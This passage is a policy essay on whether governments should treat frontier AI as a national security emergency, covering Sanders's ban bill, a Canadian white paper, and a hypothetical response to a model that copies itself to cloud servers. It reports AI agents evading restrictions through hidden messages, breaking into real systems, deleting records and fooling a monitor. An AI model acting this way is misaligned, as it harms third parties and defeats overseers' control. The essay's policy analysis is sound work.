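# Treating AI Development as a National Security Emergency: Coordinating Ministries, Parties and Levels of Government

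## What would it mean to treat AI development as a national security emergency?

Some politicians and policy groups want governments to treat the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security emergency, with the urgency, senior attention and perhaps legal powers that governments otherwise reserve for wars, pandemics and natural disasters. Their demand covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the work of building them. They mainly fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop it. They also commonly cite mass unemployment, cyberattacks and conflict between states racing to build the technology.

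Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, told the US Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress" (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He spoke of threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. His largest worry was that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He granted that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

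Bernie Sanders's speech calling AI a national emergency did not change any law. Under the National Emergencies Act (*50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*), the president can declare a national emergency, but a senator cannot. The president must then send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Senate held no vote after the speech, and Mullick (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban* that such a speech does not activate any emergency powers.

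Sanders wants Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, broadly AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work, and would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals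 and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for companies. The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The ban's scope depends on whether it covers AI that matches human cognitive ability or only AI that exceeds it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the banned system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), uses the phrase "match or exceed" and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under the summary's wording, the bill would outlaw human-level AI, which several leading companies name as their goal. Casar also highlighted a ban on "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design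 biological weapons. Some existing models might already have such characteristics.

The sponsors used recent incidents to support their case. In their September announcement, they cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems. They also described more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of hidden messages and worked together to get around restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That is a serious failure of supervision, though less serious than being unable to stop a system.

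The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee in September, Gioino reported. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress after the November midterms, but President Donald Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could still veto the bill.

### Four meanings of "emergency"

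People who call AI an emergency can mean four different things by the word, and the differences show most clearly on the day after.

A political declaration is a statement by a politician or a legislature that something is an emergency. It has no legal effect of its own. Bernie Sanders's speech in early December 2026 did not change what American AI companies could lawfully do. Such a declaration can change what people argue about in politics, but the results are hard to predict. Gioino recalled that Sanders held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours in December 2010 to protest against an extension of tax cuts. The speech made him a national figure, but the tax deal became law a week later. He may have more influence this time, since he is due to chair a Senate committee from January and could hold hearings. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*,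 read the speech as a playbook for the politics of the 2028 presidential election.

A legal declaration is a formal act under a statute that gives the executive extra powers for a limited time. In the United States, the president must proclaim the emergency and specify which provisions of law the government will act under. Until the president specifies them, nobody may use any power that a statute reserves for emergencies (*50 U.S.C. § 1631*). A president who declared AI an emergency but named no provisions would therefore gain no emergency powers. If the president did name provisions, officials could be using the powers in them the next morning, without new legislation from Congress. In Canada, the federal cabinet holds the comparable power under the Emergencies Act, subject to review by Parliament.

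A government on an emergency footing reorganizes its priorities, staff and leadership around one problem. A legal declaration is optional, because a head of government can already set the cabinet's agenda and reassign officials. Ministers immediately have a new standing meeting, and some civil servants have new work. These first changes do not impose duties on companies or take rights from citizens, but the government has to delay or stop some of its other work.

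Preparedness means the plans, powers, people and exercises that a government puts in place before a crisis. It needs no declaration, and the public might not notice it. Canada has made at least a start. The website AI Governance Tracker lists a summary report from a workshop on AI and national security scenarios. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the workshop with the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The report offers recommendations to stimulate discussion among policy makers and the public, but it is not a plan that an official has the authority and staff to carry out.

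### The AIGS white paper

The fullest proposal for treating AI as an emergency comes from Canada. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a nonpartisan not-for-profit that has advised the federal government since 2022, published it on 21 October 2025. The group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, wrote it with support from AIGS's team and expert community.

Tessari L'Allié (2025), in *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, starts from the stated aim of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the first AI systems to match or outperform people at real-world tasks. He does not claim to know when they will succeed, because nobody knows how many technical breakthroughs they still need or whether the present exponential rate of progress will continue. But the companies say they could succeed within one to three years, and he thinks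 governments will get no second chance to prepare, so he wants them to begin at once. This is a sound argument for preparing early, but it leaves open the harder question of how much other government work should give way.

He expects AGI to bring several crises that overlap:

- accidents and attacks, including a system that causes harm and resists shutdown, after which governments and laboratories might never regain control;
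- conflict between states, because whoever builds AGI first might use it to stop rivals, and rivals have reason to strike before that;
- job losses across the whole economy;
- a fiscal squeeze, as income tax revenue falls while more people need assistance;
- public unrest, serious enough that AI developers may need protection.

In response, he proposes four actions for the federal government to take by the third quarter of 2026. The leading one, "Pivot to meet the AI crisis", would put the government on an emergency footing. The prime minister would chair a permanent task force on AGI involving key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers. The government would also reassess the priority of "files and projects likely to be significantly disrupted by AGI". On a strict reading, that wording doesn't cover all government work, so a department would review a twenty-year plan for training office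 workers but leave a bridge repair alone. The accompanying rationale is broader, with leaders concentrating on the crisis and re-ranking other files accordingly.

A body that seats ministers, opposition leaders and premiers together would be unusual in Canada for two reasons. First, Canada has a cabinet government, in which the prime minister and ministers, nearly all of them members of Parliament, decide major questions together, keep their discussions secret and defend the result in public. Opposition leaders are not part of the cabinet, and their job is to criticize it. Second, Canada is a federation whose constitution divides powers between the federal government and the provinces, so a prime minister cannot give a premier orders.

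Tessari L'Allié justifies the pivot by analogy with COVID-19. He argues that the responsible course in 2020 was for top leaders to concentrate on the crisis and put other business second, and that AGI calls for the same. The pandemic also shows, though he does not mention it, that the federal government can work on an emergency footing without a federal legal declaration. Provinces used their own emergency laws, but Ottawa never declared an emergency under the federal Emergencies Act to fight the virus. The analogy is weaker on timing. When Canadian leaders dropped other work in March 2020, people could already see hospitals filling in Italy, whereas a prime minister would have to set aside popular business for AGI based on a forecast.

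Tessari L'Allié says in a single sentence that, because the crisis is so wide in scope, success "will require coordination across cabinet, parties, and jurisdictions". The measures in the rest of the white paper give this claim some support, since they touch employment, taxation, defence and critical infrastructure, and no single minister or level of government controls all of those. But he does not explain how the coordination would work, including who decides when task force members disagree, whether opposition leaders would see secret intelligence, or what a premier commits to by attending. He also does not describe how ministers, parties and premiers worked together during COVID-19, which would have been the natural place to look for an answer.

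The other three recommendations cover what the government would do after pivoting. Canada should lead the global response by starting talks on AGI, hosting a summit by early 2026 and paying for research on how to govern the technology. Tessari L'Allié considers this the government's biggest opportunity, because Canada cannot protect itself alone and is unlikely to build AGI first, which makes it a plausible neutral broker. Canada should also build resilience at home by developing computing capacity under Canadian control, diversifying supply chains, preparing the tax system for lost income tax, strengthening defences for critical infrastructure, labelling AI products and banning unacceptable capabilities. Finally, it should hold a national conversation, with public consultations whose findings would shape domestic and foreign policy.

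The deadline rested on an estimate that governments might have less than 18 months to act, ending around April 2027. In its press release, AIGS Canada (2025) described this as the time that might remain before the laboratories build smarter-than-human AI. The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September.

Ottawa did have an AI task force when the white paper appeared, and Tessari L'Allié counted it as a promising sign, along with the new post of AI minister. But it was a different kind of body, set up to gather ideas for the next AI strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) recruited experts from industry, universities and civil society to consult their networks during a "national sprint" from 1 to 31 October and submit their ideas in November. The strategy itself, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is written in the language of economic policy, with safety as a condition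 of growth. In it, the government promises sovereignty, wide adoption of AI by workers and smaller firms, and a foundation of trust and safety.

### Who has to be persuaded

International relations scholars call what Sanders and AIGS are attempting securitization. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines this as a process in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside the normal rules of politics. Analysts using the theory examine who makes the claim, what they say is in danger, whom they must convince and what they want permission to do, rather than whether the threat is real. The claim is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it. The issue then counts as securitized, even if the government has not yet used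 the exceptional measure.

| Element | Sanders's speech | AIGS white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A senator who relies on expert warnings | A not-for-profit that holds no public office |
| Threatened object | The survival of humanity; also jobs, democracy and privacy | Human control over AI; also Canadians' jobs, safety and public finances |
| Audience | Congress, with voters as a source of pressure on it | The prime minister and other federal leaders |
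| Exceptional measure | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A permanent task force across parties and governments, and a re-ranking of other files |

Neither speaker can order the measure, so both rely on the authority of others. Sanders told the Senate that he was no expert and quoted people who are. Curi planned to cite the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, as well as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The three executives' warnings carry weight because they appear to go against their companies' commercial interests, although all three companies continue to build AI.

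American voters seem more willing to accept that the threat is real than Congress is to accept the measure. Giella cited a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But a poll answer doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and a person who sees a moderate risk may still oppose a pause. Even sympathetic organizations hesitate. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but asked for "a more measured approach". The speech was a securitizing move that had not yet succeeded by the standard of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde.

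The bill is drastic in content but ordinary in procedure. Sanders wants a committee to consider it, both chambers to pass it and a permanent department to enforce it. None of that needs emergency powers, and a temporary emergency power would suit a permanent ban badly. He complains that normal politics has neglected AI, whereas securitization in the textbook sense lifts an issue out of normal politics. The AIGS proposal is exceptional mainly in who it would bring together. It suspends no rights, and the nationwide consultation it calls for would open debate where appeals to security tend to close it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regarded security as a failure to handle a problem through ordinary politics, and by that standard both proposals are milder than their language suggests.

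### An emergency to slow AI down, or to speed it up

A government could declare an AI emergency either to slow development or to speed it up. Sanders wants to slow it because he thinks the technology itself is the danger, but someone who thinks the danger is a rival country's AI could use an emergency to argue for more and faster development. Trump offered a premise for that argument when he told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead over China. He did not declare an AI emergency in those remarks. The nearest precedent is the national energy emergency he declared in January 2025, in an order that cited, among other reasons, the power needs of the next generation of technology.

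The two kinds of emergency call for different powers. To slow development, a government must be able to inspect laboratories, halt model training and restrict access to computing power. To speed it up, the government would waive permits, direct chips and electricity to favoured projects and lift rules that get in the way. But each new capability strengthens the case for both. A model that can break into a hardened network looks like a hazard to Sanders and an asset to a general who worries about Beijing. Legal powers also outlast the arguments used to justify them. If a declaration named AI as the emergency and gave the president broad authority over the laboratories, one president could use it to stop them and a later one could use it to commandeer them.

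Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Tessari L'Allié holds a version of the same view. Countries that pause by themselves, he writes, would be at the mercy of those that do not, and a global pause would take more cooperation and enforcement than the world has ever managed. He therefore leaves the choice between attempting a pause and a "CERN for AGI" to Canada's talks. The latter would be a shared international laboratory, modelled on the European physics centre, that would buy up enough talent and computing power to lead the field. A task force under the prime minister could begin work before that choice is made, but it would need an answer soon, because a government that expands its computing capacity at home while negotiating limits abroad will have to explain to its negotiating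 partners what the computers are for.

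## Is AI development the kind of problem that emergency government suits?

Governments set aside ordinary procedure when a threat moves faster than they can legislate, no single ministry can deal with it, and waiting could cause irreparable damage. People who want to treat frontier AI as an emergency argue that it meets all three conditions. Opponents answer that emergencies are temporary, while AI development is a long-running and mostly lawful industry with large benefits. Both sides can find support in the events of 2026.

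### The case for

The first reason given for emergency government is the speed of AI development. The policy essay *Radical Optionality* argues that regulators built for slower technological change struggle to keep up with AI, and that delay carries its own risks.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026),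 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, wrote that the test had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

Both milestones fall between the signing of New York's RAISE Act and its start date. The governor signed the act, which requires large AI developers to report serious incidents, in December 2025, and it applies from January 2027 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). The comparison is a little unfair, since legislators often delay a start date to give companies time to prepare. A legislature can also pass a bill quickly without a declared emergency.

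The network results should also be discounted somewhat, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released product, but a better one to conditions inside a laboratory, where developers sometimes run unreleased models without those safeguards.

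The companies themselves have acted as if safety work had fallen behind. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was the company's second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

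These pauses also support the case against emergency government, because they show that development can stop for a while without a government order. But each company decided for itself when to stop and for how long. OpenAI resumed on 1 October. Amodei noted that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which gives any company that pauses alone a strong reason to keep the pause short.

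Advocates of the emergency frame also argue that the harms fall under every ministry's remit, but this is the weakest part of their case. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests over the summer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, discusses incidents including a June breach of an Australian government health portal, and warns that such events could go unreported under European law. A failure at a technology company can therefore become a health ministry's problem. But housing policy also involves many ministries, and governments mostly manage it through ordinary committees. The 2026 incidents were also all failures of computer security, for which many governments already have a specialized agency.

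The most important claim is that some harms could not be undone, because it explains why a government should not simply wait and learn from its mistakes. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers, for example, its developers might never be sure they had found every copy.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during testing. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another model deleted a company's records. One model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless, but it found no coordination between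 models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

The time it took to find the incidents is more troubling. The earliest happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. One of the new automated monitors Anthropic tested would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A laboratory could evidently be slow to notice a loss of control, but the claim that the loss would then be permanent is still a forecast. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate the same incidents.

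### The case against

Legislators design emergency powers to be temporary. A government can give them up once a wildfire is out or a pandemic subsides, but nobody can name the equivalent moment for AI. If a prime minister declared an emergency until frontier AI was safe, each new model would raise the question of safety again, and the emergency could last for decades. The AIGS white paper avoids this difficulty by making its task force permanent, but that is more a reform of government than a response to an emergency.

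Most AI development is lawful work by private firms, and for most countries it happens abroad. A Canadian emergency declaration could not stop a training run in Texas, but it might apply to data centres in Canada, where an escaped model could be running. Foreign development therefore weakens the case for emergency control of AI development more than the case for planning a response at home.

Unlike floods and epidemics, AI also has large benefits. The Government of Canada wants its AI strategy to support a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly $200 billion, and to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. These figures come from a government promoting its own programme, but if AI delivered even a fraction of these gains, a long pause would be expensive. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development, also expects great gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction.

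Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the most developed alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, they compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argued that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concluded that AI is not normal.

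Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Their test separates proposals that the word "emergency" tends to run together:

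| Proposal | Restricts people before harm occurs | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Mostly | In part | No |
| AIGS task force | No | No | No |
| Emergency order halting all frontier training | Mostly | In part | Yes |

The middle column depends on the danger. When Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdening AI companies, they have misuse in mind, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital, for which the developer is only indirectly responsible. Their objection is much weaker for loss of control, because a developer is directly responsible if its own model breaks into the hospital during a test.

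They also doubt that extraordinary restrictions would work. Nuclear non-proliferation took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To hold back dangerous capabilities for longer, a government would need to license releases, restrict models that anyone can download and perhaps control where researchers may work. They note that the US government once criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, but later abandoned its restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking.

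They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, this includes paying people who report security flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not AI is the source of the threat.

British evidence from later in the year partly supports them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, but none of the weaknesses exploited were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Better basic security would have stopped many of these attacks. It would probably have stopped some of the summer's test incidents too, since in most cases the models got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Software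 makers are also using AI to fix flaws at record rates, and Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

Other findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. They wrote that defenders had structural advantages with earlier automated tools for finding flaws, but a senior NCSC official, Dave Chismon, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Unlike those earlier tools, which found flaws, the models in the Zero Energy test went on to take over a hardened network by themselves. In response, the NCSC wrote in a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the calculation of risk had changed for every organization.

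Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local institutions to act together, which is harder than issuing a presidential order, and they think the US federal government is bad at it. The work they describe closely resembles what AIGS wants its task force to do, and the AIGS white paper also asks for stronger defences for critical infrastructure. A government could accept the "normal technology" view and still decide that it needs emergency government to get the patching done.

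### Acute events inside a chronic problem

Emergency planners distinguish acute from chronic risks. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that needs an immediate response. A chronic risk is a pressure that builds over time, such as climate change. Emergency powers suit acute risks much better, because officials can tell when to start using them and when to stop.

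The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk in its National Risk Register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues object that the register's method leaves out the most serious AI dangers by design. Officials must estimate a likelihood, although experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. They also exclude emerging risks that are more than two years away or that they consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above that threshold. The critics point out that although influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, planners had not prepared for a virus spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

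Mengesha and colleagues say that the chronic label leaves Britain with only one active route to prepare for an acute AI crisis, a separate exercise that tests the government's general ability to respond. Officials could defend the register by saying that any list needs a cut-off, and that they would handle an AI-assisted attack on the power grid like any other cyberattack. That defence is weaker for an escaped model, which fits no familiar category. Some AI events also now fall within the register's time limit. In November the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

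A slow-building problem can contain sudden events, just as a warming climate contains individual wildfires. Mengesha and colleagues study four kinds:

- loss of control, as when an unreleased model copies itself to outside servers;
- a biological attack that AI made easier;
- a major cyberattack carried out by or with AI;
- a concentration of power, in which a person or group uses AI to gain control that others cannot check.

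The researchers favoured scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms, so their list does not show that AI dangers usually have them. Many dangers are chronic, such as job losses, falling tax revenue and the spread of faked videos, and a government would struggle to say when any of these became an emergency. Even acute events may go unnoticed at first. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its misbehaving agents.

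A legal declaration of emergency could suit an escaped model or an attack on the power grid, because either would call for fast action over a limited period. It suits AI development as a whole much less well, because development will continue for years and needs rules that companies can plan around.

### Where the Canadian government stands

The Canadian government treats AI mainly as a chronic problem, although its language has become stronger. Its June 2026 strategy refers to "profound strategic risk" but also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the same amount as for a programme to help artists and other creators use AI. It also promises to work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats, but the strategy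 does not specify who would take charge if that protection failed.

The government reports in the same document that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Someone who wants AI treated as an emergency would take this as a sign that the public is ready for stronger measures, but the government sees it as low trust that holds back adoption, and offers training and safeguards in response.

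Ministers faced the question more directly in September, after a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he answered, "We take all the risks seriously." He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI being developed by LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit.

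Prime Minister Mark Carney called that week for an international "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which financial authorities coordinate their rules. This partly matches the AIGS proposal that Canada lead international talks. But the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired, is a standing institution that works through agreed standards. His choice of model suggests that he sees AI as a long-term problem of international supervision. In these September statements, neither he nor Solomon proposed an emergency declaration or a task force with opposition leaders and premiers.

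### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could narrow it. People disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance suddenly or gradually, and how long companies can keep others from obtaining a dangerous capability. They also disagree about whether defenders can fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, and whether a loss of control could be permanent.

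Even people with opposed long-term forecasts agree on part of this. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) sets out what proponents of the "normal technology" view share with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain mostly a normal tool unless and until strong AGI arrives, and that it would keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The Zero Energy results are some evidence against that forecast but do not refute it. They also show why unreliability is limited comfort, since an attacker can pay for many failed attempts at $168 each, while a hospital cannot tolerate many failures.

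The rest of the disagreement is about when emergency government is justified, and new test results will not settle it. People can agree on the size of a risk and still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts a lawful business. They can also agree that legislatures are too slow but disagree about whether to bypass or reform them. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards reform, because they expect other powerful technologies to follow AI and do not want governments to claim new powers each time.

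People who agree that AI is hard to predict can still disagree about what governments should do. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the September conference that a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction is a "gut vibe check" and not a measurement. He concludes that policy should focus on the technology as it exists and what people can foresee in the near future. Mengesha and colleagues also think AI is hard to predict, but they conclude that governments should prepare for many possible crises without waiting for a reliable probability. LawAI similarly argues that deep uncertainty about powerful AI is itself a reason to build government capacity now. A government could build that capacity before deciding whether AI is an emergency, but it would still have to settle what officials may do with it and who may order its use.

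## What would a government have to be able to do in an AI crisis?

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI model that is more capable than any on sale. The model copies itself to cloud servers it has rented in Ontario, Quebec and Alberta, and in Ireland and Singapore. Nobody has been harmed yet, and every public service still works. A government can learn from this scenario without considering it likely. Mengesha and colleagues, who use a very similar example, point out that officials can already ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible for responding and what legal powers they would need.

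The response has five functions: detecting the escape, attributing it (establishing what happened and who or what caused it), deciding what to do, containing the copies and recovering. The hours below are illustrative, and in a real case the functions would overlap.

### From the first alarm to recovery

The response can begin only when somebody notices the copying, which could be days after it happens. The developer is the most likely to notice, from its own logs. A cloud provider might notice first, because a frontier model needs large numbers of specialized chips, and a new customer who suddenly rents hundreds of them stands out. A government would probably hear about it from one of the two. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, call this problem detection asymmetry: for most types of AI incident, developers see nearly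 all the early signs and have the least institutional incentive to report them.

Some signs could appear before any copying. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators. They include manipulation of human operators and scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to follow instructions. These signs help only if the developer monitors the models it uses in-house as closely as the ones it sells.

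By about hour six, the developer has called Washington, and Ottawa hears from an American official or a cloud company's Canadian staff. The caller needs a number that someone answers at night, and that person has to understand the call. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal body that handles cyberattacks, has people who can trace an intrusion, but they might need help judging what this model could do next.

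Between hours six and eighteen, officials try to confirm the report and work out who or what caused the escape. Similar evidence could fit a model that acted by itself, a foreign state that stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an employee who moved them. The government's response depends on the cause, since it can threaten a foreign state or arrest an employee. Its experts need the developer's logs and the results of earlier tests to tell these cases apart.

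The United States has started to build some of this knowledge. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials with such an assessment would know roughly what the escaped model could attack. Canadian officials would have to ask Washington or the company for this information, unless the Canadian AI Safety Institute had tested the model.

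Governments should warn other countries about an AI incident without waiting for a complete explanation of it. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for escalating an incident, partly because responders can rarely establish it in a first assessment. The international rules on disease outbreaks likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

By the end of the first day, someone has to decide what to switch off. The fastest route is probably to ask the cloud companies to suspend the suspicious accounts under their own terms of service. A government order matters more if a provider refuses or fears that other customers will sue, but it is unclear whether Canadian law allows a federal minister to give one. A wide shutdown could do more damage than the model has done so far, because hospitals and payroll systems may run in the same data centres. Japan AISI, the Japanese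 government's AI safety institute, warns that organizations that cannot see what an AI system is doing may suspend far more than they need to. It wants them to build in ways to observe a system and isolate only the part that has gone wrong. To choose between a narrow shutdown and a wide one, a Canadian minister would want a list, made in advance, of the public services that depend on each data centre.

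Containment would work best if every provider acted at the same time. If providers shut down servers in Ontario at noon and in Singapore at midnight, the remaining copies would have twelve hours to move. Ottawa therefore needs to reach Dublin and Singapore as well as three provinces. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that governments draft agreements before a crisis and keep diplomatic back-channels open, so that leaders do not have to negotiate from scratch. Technicians also have to save enough evidence to learn what happened, but they must guard any copy of the model they save.

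A government's first attempt to stop a rogue AI matters a great deal, because later ones may not work. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, an American research organization, examined technical tools for fighting a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. One idea is to release a specialized AI to hunt down the rogue one, but he considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of the second AI too.

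By now journalists may have the story. The government needs one spokesperson, perhaps the prime minister or a minister named in advance, and the premiers and the company should have the same facts. Allied governments should hear before the public does. The spokesperson will have to admit that nobody knows how many copies exist, because if the government reassures people and later has to take it back, they will find the next announcement harder to believe. Operators of power grids and hospitals need a separate message with technical instructions.

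Recovery would take weeks or months. Engineers would rebuild affected machines and replace every password the model could have read, while cloud companies watched for similar rentals. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it argues that governments must invest immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core part of a country's strategy for competing in AI. Someone would also have to decide when to end the response, even though no search can prove that every copy of the model is gone.

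### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

A single scenario is a poor basis for a national plan, because the actual crisis will probably be different. Mengesha and colleagues instead propose capability-based planning, an approach borrowed from defence and homeland security. Planners imagine a wide range of crises, work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritise the abilities useful in many of them.

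The choice of scenarios can still distort the result. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once built a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list leaned towards terrorism accordingly. To limit this kind of bias, Mengesha and colleagues sampled scenarios systematically within each of their four classes of threat. They described each class along three yes-or-no axes. For loss of control, the axes are:

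- whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widely spread;
- whether the harm is tangible or intangible;
- whether the AI has begun to improve itself.

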